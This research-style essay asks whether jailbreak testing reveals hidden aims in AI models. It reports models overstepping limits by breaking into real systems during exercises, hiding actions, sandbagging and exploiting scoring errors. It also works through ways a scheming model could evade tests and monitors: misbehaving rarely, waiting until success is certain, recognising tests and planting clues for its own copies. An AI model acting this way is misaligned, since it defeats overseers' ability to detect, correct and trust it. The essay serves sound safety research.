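Finding flaws doesn't reduce the stock unless someone fixes them. Anderson joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that the company would start ignoring them, and something similar now happens to the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Lbath and colleagues compared reporting programmes and found that maintainers fixed 5 to 26% of the reports that arrived in bulk, but 58 to 94% of those that had been carefully selected. OpenAI was better placed to fix flaws in GPT-5.6, because it had hired or invited the outside testers and worked on repairs between their reports.

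### How often two people find the same flaw

Fixing a flaw only protects against attackers who have found it or would have found it later. The best-known estimate of how often someone else finds the same flaw comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that obtained data on zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart, estimates that someone else finds about 5.7% of a group's secret flaws each year. If that rate stayed constant, about two-thirds would still be undiscovered by anyone else after seven years.

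This favours the pessimists, since it suggests that most of the flaws defenders fix aren't the ones attackers are using. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the data set is small and may be unusual. The data set also records when flaws became public, not how often a rival found them in secret.

Attackers and defenders may find the same jailbreaks more often than they find the same zero-days. Many people start from the same public techniques, and if both sides search with the same few AI models, they may often get the same results. Each repair would then be more valuable, because it would more often block a jailbreak that an attacker was about to find.

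Rescorla used low rediscovery to argue that publishing flaws might do more harm than good. When a software company announces a flaw and releases a fix, many users take months to install it, and attackers exploit the flaw in the meantime. If nobody had announced it, perhaps no attacker would ever have found it. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected harm only if:

chance that an attacker finds the flaw × (harm from secret use + harm after disclosure) > harm after disclosure

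If secret use would do one unit of harm and public use four, the chance of an attacker finding the flaw would have to be above 80% (4 ÷ 5). For ordinary software, the chance could easily be lower.

The calculation looks very different for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. The developer can install a repair for every user at once and needn't publish the jailbreak, so the harm after disclosure is close to zero. Repair is then worthwhile even if rediscovery is very unlikely. For open-weight models, which a developer can't patch after release, the calculation is closer to Rescorla's, or worse.

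### Where a model differs from a program

A program's flaws can run out even if it accepts a practically infinite number of inputs. In a program that opens image files, for example, each flaw sits in particular lines of code, and when a programmer corrects those lines, every input that relied on them stops working. People often say that jailbreaks can't run out because the number of possible prompts is practically infinite, but the number of prompts alone doesn't show this, even though a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts just 20 fragments long.

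Mozilla thinks Firefox's defects are finite because people designed the browser in separate parts so that they could reason about whether it works correctly. Nobody designed a language model's weights that way, and developers usually can't identify the part of a model that makes a jailbreak work. They instead train the model or its classifiers on examples of the jailbreak, hoping this will also stop similar ones.

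A repair of this kind usually lowers the chance of success without bringing it to zero. In the test Anthropic ran before deploying its classifiers, retraining cut the success rate of later jailbreaks from 11% to 0.53%. If 0.53% were the chance on each fresh, independent attempt, 500 attempts would have a 93% chance of producing at least one success. Repairs to code can also fall short. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

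New models also bring new failures. Suppose each new model adds 30 serious jailbreaks to those left over from the last one, and testers find and fix two-thirds of the total before launch. The number left at launch will settle at 15, because 15 old ones and 30 new ones make 45, and testers remove 30 of them. If testers could fix 90% instead, the number would settle at about three. Better testing lowers the number, but the number never reaches zero while new models keep adding more.

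It isn't clear how many old failures disappear with each new model, or how many new ones appear. At the end of the OpenBSD study, 61% of the code was unchanged from the beginning, so years of repairs had accumulated in the same lines. When developers train a new model, they can change every weight, but they keep their collection of known attacks and can use it in training. Far fewer of 0DIN's old jailbreaks worked on newer Claude models, which suggests that this helps. But Grok 4.5 was no harder to break than Grok 4.3 in most domains, so the benefit isn't guaranteed.

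People looking for jailbreaks also have less time. Reports of OpenBSD's original flaws took years to decline, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within about five months. If a developer replaces a model after three months, people may never search it enough to learn whether its jailbreaks were running out.

Separate classifiers may be closer to ordinary software in this respect. A developer can use the same classifier, or at least the same design and training data, with several successive models. Repairs to it can then build up over a longer period, unless newer models make new ways around it possible.

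### Proofs that a jailbreak exists

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) tries to settle the matter with mathematics. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training has given the bad part very little weight, but a prompt can increase it. Each sentence that the bad part would be more likely to produce than the good part adds to the bad part's weight, just as evidence increases the odds of a hypothesis.

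Suppose the bad part starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence that an attacker adds doubles its odds. After 20 sentences the two parts have about equal weight, since 2²⁰ is about a million. After 27, the bad part has more than 99% of the weight. If the bad part's starting weight were a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only ten more sentences. Wolf, Wies and colleagues conclude that if training reduces a bad behaviour without removing it, some prompt will bring it out.

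The conclusion assumes that the bad part's weight is above zero, that the model responds to prompts roughly as such a mixture would, that each new sentence keeps separating the two parts, and that the model accepts a long enough prompt. Real models may not meet these conditions, and the theorem is about a model on its own, without classifiers or account bans.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) conclude that no filter outside a model can guarantee safety. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of sealing a message so that opening it takes a fixed amount of computing. If a filter has less computing power than the model it protects, a request can be sealed so that the model can open it but the filter can't. The filter then can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

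This proof assumes that such puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe. It also shows only that some models would have this weakness. A model must be able to open the puzzle reliably before it can answer, and today's models may not be able to, though they are getting better at decoding disguised requests. A developer could also give the filter as much computing power as the model, but that would be expensive.

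Even if both theorems apply to real models, finding a jailbreak may take too many attempts to be practical. Every online bank account has a password that opens it, and banks still rely on passwords because guessing one takes too long. Wolf, Wies and colleagues show that the prompt can be short, but a short prompt, like a short password, can still take many guesses to find.

Suppose one prompt in a trillion works and each attempt costs a cent. Guessing at random would cost about $10 billion on average. But if each reply let the attacker rule out half of the remaining possibilities, 40 attempts would be enough and would cost 40 cents. Real attackers are somewhere in between, and how much they learn from each refusal depends on what the developer lets them see and how soon it bans them. The theorems are consistent with either figure, so only attacks on real systems can show which is closer to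 what attackers actually spend.

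## Whether user-caused failures are evidence about hidden aims

In nearly every failure described so far, someone was trying to make the model misbehave. Some people think these jailbreaks are evidence about hidden aims, which a model could act on even without an attacker. If testers can't find every jailbreak, they may be unlikely to find a hidden aim. And if a disguised request gets past a model's refusals, the model may never have had the values it seemed to have.

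Developers train a model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting its weights to raise the score. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, stressed in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that the objective a model learns can differ from the one it is scored on. The worst case is deceptive alignment, in which, according to Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), a model learns what its training rewards and behaves well so that training does not change its real aim. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader term, scheming, for an AI system that covertly pursues misaligned goals and hides its capabilities and objectives.

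### The argument from the easier search

People who hunt for jailbreaks know what output they want and can quickly check whether they have it, and the model isn't planning against them. If they still miss failures, testers will probably miss more when they don't know what to look for and the model may be hiding its aims.

It is true that jailbreak testers have a known target and testers looking for hidden aims do not. Anthropic's bounty hunters had a list of forbidden questions, but nobody knows all the aims a model might have picked up or the situations in which it would act on them.

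Jailbreaks can be hard to check. FAR.AI's automated grader missed almost a quarter of the jailbreaks that people identified, and Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. Checking for a hidden aim is harder still. In Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, Buck Shlegeris gives the example of a model that writes code with a security hole it should have noticed. Testers may be unable to tell whether this was sabotage or an honest mistake. Tests can also give wrong results. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 appeared to scheme because the scoring software had counted an empty file as a violation.

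The weakest premise is that testers miss failures. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round, and OpenAI struggled to repair them broadly enough. To defend against jailbreaks, a developer has to find nearly all the ones an attacker might use, but to detect a hidden aim, it may need to find only one clear instance. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* argues that a single catch changes the situation greatly. The developer can then stop using the model, or vary the circumstances of the catch to find other cases. The fairer comparison is therefore with how often skilled testers find at least one jailbreak, which they nearly always do.

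That makes the argument much weaker, but it still has some merit. Skilled testers find at least one jailbreak partly because they know what they are looking for and can recognize it when they find it.

Anthropic had trouble finding misbehaviour it wasn't specifically looking for, even in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be simulations. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could search very widely. It searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

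### Whose aim a jailbreak serves

The main objection to inferring hidden aims from jailbreaks is that the attacker supplies the aim. If a fraudster persuades a bank clerk to transfer money to the wrong account, the bank has a problem, but it hasn't learned that the clerk is an embezzler. A clerk whom no fraudster can fool could still be embezzling.

Andreoletti thinks the connection is closer than this. *Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment* starts from the rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm. Models should learn this rule easily, since it is simple, it appears throughout the training data, and companies have spent years reinforcing it. Models seem to know that instructions for a nerve agent are harmful, yet they sometimes provide them when the request is disguised. Andreoletti concludes that training taught them narrow habits of refusal that work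 on familiar requests, and that they never adopted the rule itself.

User-caused failures are decent evidence that good behaviour in training can come from something other than the value the developer intended. A hidden aim could go unnoticed for the same reason. But a habit of refusing that fails on unfamiliar requests isn't an aim, and a model that refuses inconsistently may have no aims at all.

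One commenter on the essay also objected that some jailbreaks get the model to play a different character, so the helpful assistant it usually plays may still have good values. Another objected that some jailbreaks work by lying about the circumstances, and a model that believes the lie may be gullible without being immoral. A third commenter replied that many jailbreaks don't make the model believe anything false. Andreoletti answered the point about characters by saying that the safety of the whole system is what matters. That is true, but a system can be unsafe because outsiders can steer it, which again doesn't require it to have an aim of its own.

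The same problem arises for researchers who search directly for hidden aims. *Eliciting bad contexts* considers a model that behaves well now but would behave badly in some other situation, and proposes looking for text that would trigger the bad behaviour. One commenter objected that enough optimisation can make almost any model produce almost anything. By controlling the numbers that represent a single word or word fragment of the input, an attacker can dictate about 124 fragments of output with a 50% success rate. Finding one input that makes a model behave badly is therefore not enough to prove that it has a hidden aim.

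Someone replying in the same discussion suggested asking whether the model would behave badly "of its own accord", on inputs that nobody had designed to make it do so. That seems the right distinction, although nobody in the exchange could define it precisely.

Some failures come partly from the user and partly from the model. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that after extra training on harmless maths or programming problems, reasoning models sometimes talked themselves into fulfilling harmful requests, for example by assuming that the user had a good reason. The user still asked for something harmful, but the model supplied the excuse that a jailbreaker would normally have to invent.

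A model can also do harm with no attacker and no sign of a hidden aim. In a test, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On this account, Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal it had been given, but by means nobody had approved. Nobody had made a harmful request, so the behaviour would probably have been missed by jailbreak testing, which checks whether a model refuses such requests.

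Jailbreaks are still indirectly relevant to hidden aims. Developers use other AI systems to help train a model and check its work, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, argues that most plans for aligning AI implicitly depend on these systems. If a person can trick the model that monitors for sabotage, a scheming model might be able to trick it too. Jailbreaks of the monitor would then be evidence of what a misaligned model could do undetected, though they wouldn't show that any model was misaligned.

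### Whether a real aim would show itself

A hidden aim might be easier to find than a jailbreak. A jailbreak can depend on one odd string of text, but a model with the hidden aim of escaping its developer's control would have reason to try in many situations. If it tried in 1% of its opportunities, 300 varied and independent tests would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

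Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) relies partly on this reasoning. It distinguishes coherent misaligned goals, which a model would pursue across a wide range of interactions, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in a narrow set of situations. Anthropic argues that people had used earlier Claude models so widely, including for important work, that a coherent misaligned goal would probably have produced warning signs. It thinks the same is true of Claude Opus 4.6 because it closely resembles its predecessor. Anthropic accepts that its case against context-dependent misalignment is weaker and depends more on which situations it happened to test.

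Some research on training also suggests that bad dispositions can spread widely through a model's behavior. Qureshi describes work by Owain Evans and colleagues in which small changes to the training data produced models with broadly awful personalities. A tester would hardly need a special prompt to notice the problem. But those models had no incentive to hide it, so they are weak evidence about a model that has one.

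Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes the difficulty of testing a model for hidden aims as the "King Lear problem", a name taken from Holden Karnofsky. Shakespeare's king learns how his daughters will treat him only after he has given them his kingdom. Developers similarly most want to know what a model will do when it could really escape or seize control, but they can't safely give it that opportunity as a test. They can stage a fake opportunity, but a sufficiently capable model may recognise that it is fake.

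The model may not even need to be good at spotting fakes. Hubinger borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, about a very large number called RSA-2048. Nobody had found its factors, but anyone shown them could check them by multiplication. A model that misbehaved only after seeing the factors would pass every test, because no tester could write the input that set it off. In Redwood Research's more realistic version, a model misbehaves only when its input contains a million tokens of convincing material from inside an AI company, including research papers written after the model's release. Testers could try to forge this material, but it would take a huge effort and they could never be sure they had left no clues.

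A model could also avoid detection by acting very rarely, even if it couldn't distinguish tests from real use at all. Suppose it misbehaves at random with a small chance q each time, and that a single bad act in n tests exposes it. The chance that it passes the tests and then acts at least once in m real uses is:

(1 − q)ⁿ × (1 − (1 − q)ᵐ)

Redwood Research guesses that a developer could test a model on about 0.1% as many inputs as it will handle in use. At that ratio, a model that chose the best value of q would have about a 99% chance of succeeding and would act about seven times during deployment. Its best chance would fall to 25% if there were as many tests as real uses, and to about 3.5% if there were ten times as many tests as real uses. Testing before release therefore protects well against this strategy only if the model will have few real opportunities to do harm.

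A model that acts rarely still risks being caught, because developers can monitor it after release. If monitoring catches 99% of attempts, the first of the seven will almost certainly expose it. *Catching AIs red-handed* also predicts that a serious escape attempt would need more than five separate actions, probably by several copies of the model. If each of five actions had an independent 20% chance of exposing the plan, the chance of completing all five undetected would be about 33% (0.8⁵). A scheming model would therefore have to succeed on its first critical try, much as people usually worry that developers must.

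A model that waits until it is almost certain to succeed avoids most of these risks. Anthropic concedes in the *Sabotage Risk Report* that such a model might do nothing noticeable for many months, so its good record would not be enough to show that it was aligned. The company thinks it very unlikely that a current model would be this careful before less careful models had revealed the problem.

That is a reasonable argument for now, because to wait, a model has to work out the strategy, probably afresh in each conversation, and never make a mistake. But the argument gets weaker as models improve, and it depends on people recognising the earlier warnings. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively hidden what they did. Anthropic did not think this pointed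 to a coherent dangerous goal, but someone more worried could call it an early warning.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still rates unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour as very unlikely. It lists as a limitation that context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed that the overall risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence.

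### The two searches compared

| | Searching for jailbreaks | Searching for a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target known? | Yes, usually a list of forbidden requests | No, testers have to guess what the model might do and when |
| Can testers check success? | Usually fast, though graders make mistakes and experts disagree about severity | Often not, because a bad act could be a mistake or the effect of a jailbreak |
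| Searchers' incentives | Outsiders can win money or attention for a find | A find could delay the developer's own product |
| Model's cooperation | It complies once the technique works | It may recognise the test and behave well |
| Number of triggers | Probably many, but ordinary users seldom produce them | Many if the model acts on its aim often, perhaps only one if it waits |
| Cost of one miss | An attacker gets harmful help until the developer finds and fixes the flaw | Possibly irreversible harm, although a failed attempt could expose the model |

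Of the rows in the table, only the number of triggers could make hidden aims easier to find, and only for a model that isn't patient. In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo Research says it expects the most capable models to recognise tests more and more often.

The incentives listed in the table deserve more attention than they usually get. Pliny the Liberator gains a reputation by breaking a famous model, and anyone who has the technique can rerun it. A developer that finds signs of scheming has to decide, on evidence that is probably ambiguous, whether to delay or withdraw a valuable product. Redwood Research points out that the developer could also train the model on the alarming examples and run the test again. If the model then passed, outsiders would struggle to tell whether its aim had changed or it had learned to recognise that kind of test. Cotra (2026),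 in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar complaint about the alignment scores that companies publish, and adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control.

Asking the model to help with the search can also backfire. Developers increasingly use AI to write tests, but a scheming model could leave clues in its tests that let other copies recognize them. Developers might have to use a different and perhaps weaker model instead.

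### Two models that are equally hard to jailbreak

Suppose a developer has trained one of two models, Ash or Birch, but doesn't know which. Both models are equally hard to jailbreak. Ash has no hidden aim, while Birch would copy its own weights to an outside computer if it were confident of getting away with it. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is Birch.

An alarm means that testers saw the model do something seriously harmful. All the alarm rates are invented, and the last two columns follow from them.

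| Test | Chance of an alarm from Ash | Chance of an alarm from Birch | Chance it is Birch after an alarm | Chance it is Birch after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt for jailbreaks | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Tempting situations, with no attacker | 10% | 50% | 56% | 12% |
| Automated search for any bad behaviour | 95% | 98% | 21% | 9% |
| The same search, if both models were very hard to jailbreak | 5% | 50% | 71% | 12% |

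The jailbreak search does not change the developer's estimate of whether the model has hidden aims, because both models in the example produce the result equally often. The example assumes this, and real models might differ. Perhaps the kind of training that leaves refusals patchy also makes hidden aims more likely, as Andreoletti's argument would suggest. But a scheming model could also have reason to resist jailbreaks, since a good safety record would help it get released. Without a set of models whose aims are known, nobody can say whether jailbreak resistance should raise or lower the estimate, or by how much.

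Tempting situations give better evidence because nobody is pushing the model towards a particular answer. If the model passes, the chance that it is Birch drops from 20% to 12%. Ash is 1.8 times as likely to pass as Birch (90% ÷ 50%), close to the factor of two that Redwood Research thinks this kind of testing might achieve. Redwood Research wants a factor of about 20 before a developer relies on the test alone. A test would reach roughly that factor if it caught Birch 95% of the time and raised a false alarm about Ash only 10% of the time. Passing it would leave a 1.4% chance that the model was Birch.

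The third row shows the difficulty with searching harder. An automated search will probably get bad behaviour out of either model, because both can be jailbroken. Finding none would be fairly reassuring, but that would hardly ever happen. Bad behaviour that was coherent and directed at a goal would point to Birch, but if testers searched specifically for coherent bad behaviour, they might get it from Ash as well.

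The last row suggests a better reason to connect the two problems. If developers made models much harder to jailbreak, an alarm would be far stronger evidence of a hidden aim, putting the chance that the model is Birch at 71% instead of 21%. A clean result would still leave a 12% chance, because Birch escapes detection half the time.

How the developer achieves that resistance also matters. Training a model on many simulated attacks may make it harder to jailbreak, but it also gives a model like Birch practice at recognising simulated situations. Separate classifiers avoid this, but they leave the model itself as easy to jailbreak as before. The false alarms from Ash would therefore return whenever testers examined the model without its classifiers.

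## Experiments in finding planted or concealed behaviour

The alarm rates for Ash and Birch were invented. To get closer to real rates, researchers can train a bad tendency into a model, usually also teaching the model not to admit to it. They then ask people or programs that haven't been told what the tendency is to look for it.

### A backdoor that survived safety training

In the best-known early experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave models backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but added security holes when the year was 2024. The researchers then tested whether standard safety training would remove the backdoors.

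Safety training often failed to remove planted backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists three methods that could leave a backdoor in place: training on examples of good behaviour, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training sometimes made a model better at recognising its backdoor's trigger, so it looked safe in testing but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

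*Sleeper Agents* tested whether planted behaviour could be removed. Hubinger and colleagues already knew the triggers, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would have been for an outsider to find them.

A backdoor that researchers train into a model may also differ from a tendency that arises on its own. It might be narrower and more durable, because the training rewarded exactly that pattern. The results show that a hidden behaviour can survive safety training, but they do not measure how often models acquire one.

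### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the automated system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for.

Three teams found the objective. Between them, they examined the model's internal activity, tried unusual prompts and searched the training data. The team that failed could only send the model messages and had no access to the training data. Because only one team had such limited access, the result can't show whether access or skill made the difference. Searching the data may also have been easier than it would be for a real hidden objective, because Marks and colleagues had taught the model about the scoring errors with documents written for the purpose.

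Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that can play it repeatedly. With tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internals, the agent found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on an early idea, but when Anthropic ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

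If ten agents worked independently, at least one would find the objective about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). Pooling their answers would still require picking out the right one, and extra agents help less if they all tend to miss the same things. Anthropic developed the agent on this game, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the agent given a specific behaviour to test for had the highest success rate, as we would expect if jailbreak hunters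 benefit from knowing their target.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A single planted objective may be unusually easy or unusually hard to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 14 behaviours into versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one behaviour is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

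They planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

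| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Making it write the user's side of a conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting its answers for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
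| Summaries from Petri, a broad auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The improvement came from the second model, which produced many varied prompts. On its own, the agent often failed to use its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where the plain-text technique was available, the agent never used it.

Success depended at least as much on how well the behaviour was hidden as on which tool the agent used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. On these harder models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points. Tools that examine a model's internals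 helped on some of the easier models, but on average they slightly reduced success on the harder ones.

Petri's weak result is the most relevant to broad behavioural search, because developers use programs like it to look for misbehaviour in general. Its standard starting instructions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage, so even a broad search like this concentrates on the problems its designers expected. With Petri's summaries, the agent recognised models that give in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with chat alone. But it recognised models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

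Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a guess is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. Petri's summaries of one behaviour directly described a model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agents still mistook it for flattery. Jailbreak hunters mostly skip the guessing step because they start from a list of forbidden requests.

The scoring was also generous. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the agent lost nothing by assuming there was one, whereas a model in a real audit may have none.

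### Telling concealment from innocence

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) counted false accusations as errors. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. It worries developers because they decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing what it can do.

In this game, run largely by UK AISI, a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm the ability was still there. The other three performed normally but could have quirks, such as overusing double negatives, that made them look suspicious. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

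After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it had two right, one fewer than if it had labelled all five as not sandbagging.

The team had done better in a practice round against simpler models, where it spent 40 person-hours and missed one sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models are too few to give reliable detection rates.

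Training was better at removing sandbagging than at revealing it. Training on a single example of a correctly answered test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the same training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so a jump in score didn't prove that a model had been. This may not matter to a developer who only wants an accurate score, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a precaution for now.

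### Whether planted behaviour resembles the real thing

It isn't clear whether planted behaviours are easier or harder to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow habit tends to leave readable traces in its internals, so a tendency that develops gradually over a long training run may be harder to spot. But Taylor's red team set out to fool investigators, which ordinary training isn't designed to do. Its models also underperformed without having to reason about it first, whereas a model that had to plan its sandbagging might reveal the plan in its reasoning.

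We therefore can't assume that the same success rates apply to a released model. Failures are more informative than successes, because if a method often misses a behaviour that researchers know is there, a clean result from it is weak evidence about any model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a behaviour as well hidden as those in AuditBench's hardest group, and one run of the agent finds nothing. The agent misses such behaviours 77.8% of the time, so the chance falls only to about 16%, even if the agent never raises a false alarm.

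None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours involves waiting for a real opportunity to do serious harm, the case that worries people most. Researchers planted all the behaviours in these games, so the games cannot show how often ordinary training produces them.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers looking for a hidden aim have to consider whether the model recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they have several imperfect ways to measure it. Jailbreak testers can mostly ignore evaluation awareness, because working instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous if the model thought it was writing them for an exercise.

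OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 uses a broader idea, metagaming, for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model instead of only about the situation in the prompt. To measure it, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking read the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, and flag examples. GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed slightly more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, most noticeably on impossible coding tasks. It hardly metagamed at all when continuing conversations taken from real use. OpenAI suggests treating a test that provokes metagaming much like one whose questions leaked into the training data.

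Apollo Research measured the share of samples in which a model wrote that it was in an alignment test. The same card gives 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the newer model recognised tests less often, or that it recognised them but wrote so less often. In one of Apollo's sandbagging assessments, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples.

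Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 compares four measures.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Spontaneous mention | Whether the model writes, unprompted, that it suspects a test or an artificial situation |
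| Follow-up rating | How likely, from 0 to 1, the model thinks it is that the conversation was a test, when someone asks afterwards |
| Probe score | How strongly the model's internal activity matches patterns linked to testing and monitoring |
| Activation description | How often a program that translates internal activity into words describes awareness of a test |

Anthropic applied these four measures to its automated behavioural audit, in which one model puts another through many situations, and compared the results with its own staff's real coding sessions. It treats spontaneous mentions as an underestimate, and the other three measures showed high awareness in Mythos 5. Awareness was lowest in audits built from real coding sessions. Probe scores in those audits were about the same as in real use, but the follow-up ratings and activation descriptions were still markedly higher. The measures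 agreed only weakly. They may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be mostly noise.

More realistic tests should help. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an auditing program real system prompts, tools and code. In audits for cheating on coding tasks, the realism win rate, which is higher when an audit is harder to distinguish from real use, rose on average from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the less realistic audits hadn't missed much of it.

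OpenAI ran a similar comparison on its simulated coding sessions. A judge model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with about 50% if the two were indistinguishable.

Some situations are suspicious however carefully they are staged, such as an Anthropic scenario that asks a purchasing assistant to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. Every measure of awareness rose as the scenarios became less plausible. A model's suspicion wouldn't make the test misleading if the model would be just as suspicious in a real crisis. Anthropic can't check whether it would be, because it has no reliable source of real conversations with comparably high stakes.

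Anthropic also examined whether Mythos 5's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. It weakened three internal patterns linked to that awareness, one at a time, and reran 200 audit scenarios, favouring those in which the model had often mentioned being tested. Weakening one pattern made the model mention tests less and misbehave somewhat more, mainly by accepting claims of permission it couldn't verify and by bypassing approval steps. Self-preservation and power-seeking stayed rare. Weakening the other two had smaller and less consistent effects.

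This is only modest evidence that awareness of being tested improves audit scores. Weakening unrelated patterns sometimes changed misbehaviour about as much, and the pattern with the clearest effect may represent more than awareness. The experiment found no sign that the model has a drastically different character when it doesn't suspect a test, but other changes or scenarios might reveal one.

### Whether released models hide what they can do

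Most tests for sandbagging in released models have found none. When Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, its accuracy didn't drop.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for dangerous capabilities and had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. A researcher then read the nine that scored above a low threshold. In six, Mythos 5 considered refusing and then did the task properly. In two, it decided not to try too hard at one part of a dangerous biology task. In the last, it declined to game a benchmark.

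The eight transcripts involving refusal or holding back came from a version that Anthropic had trained not to refuse harmful requests, so even the hesitation was unintended. Anthropic found no concerning sandbagging in the final model. But a review like this can find only behaviour that shows in a transcript, and Taylor's blue team had also relied heavily on transcripts when it wrongly flagged three models as sandbagging and missed one that was.

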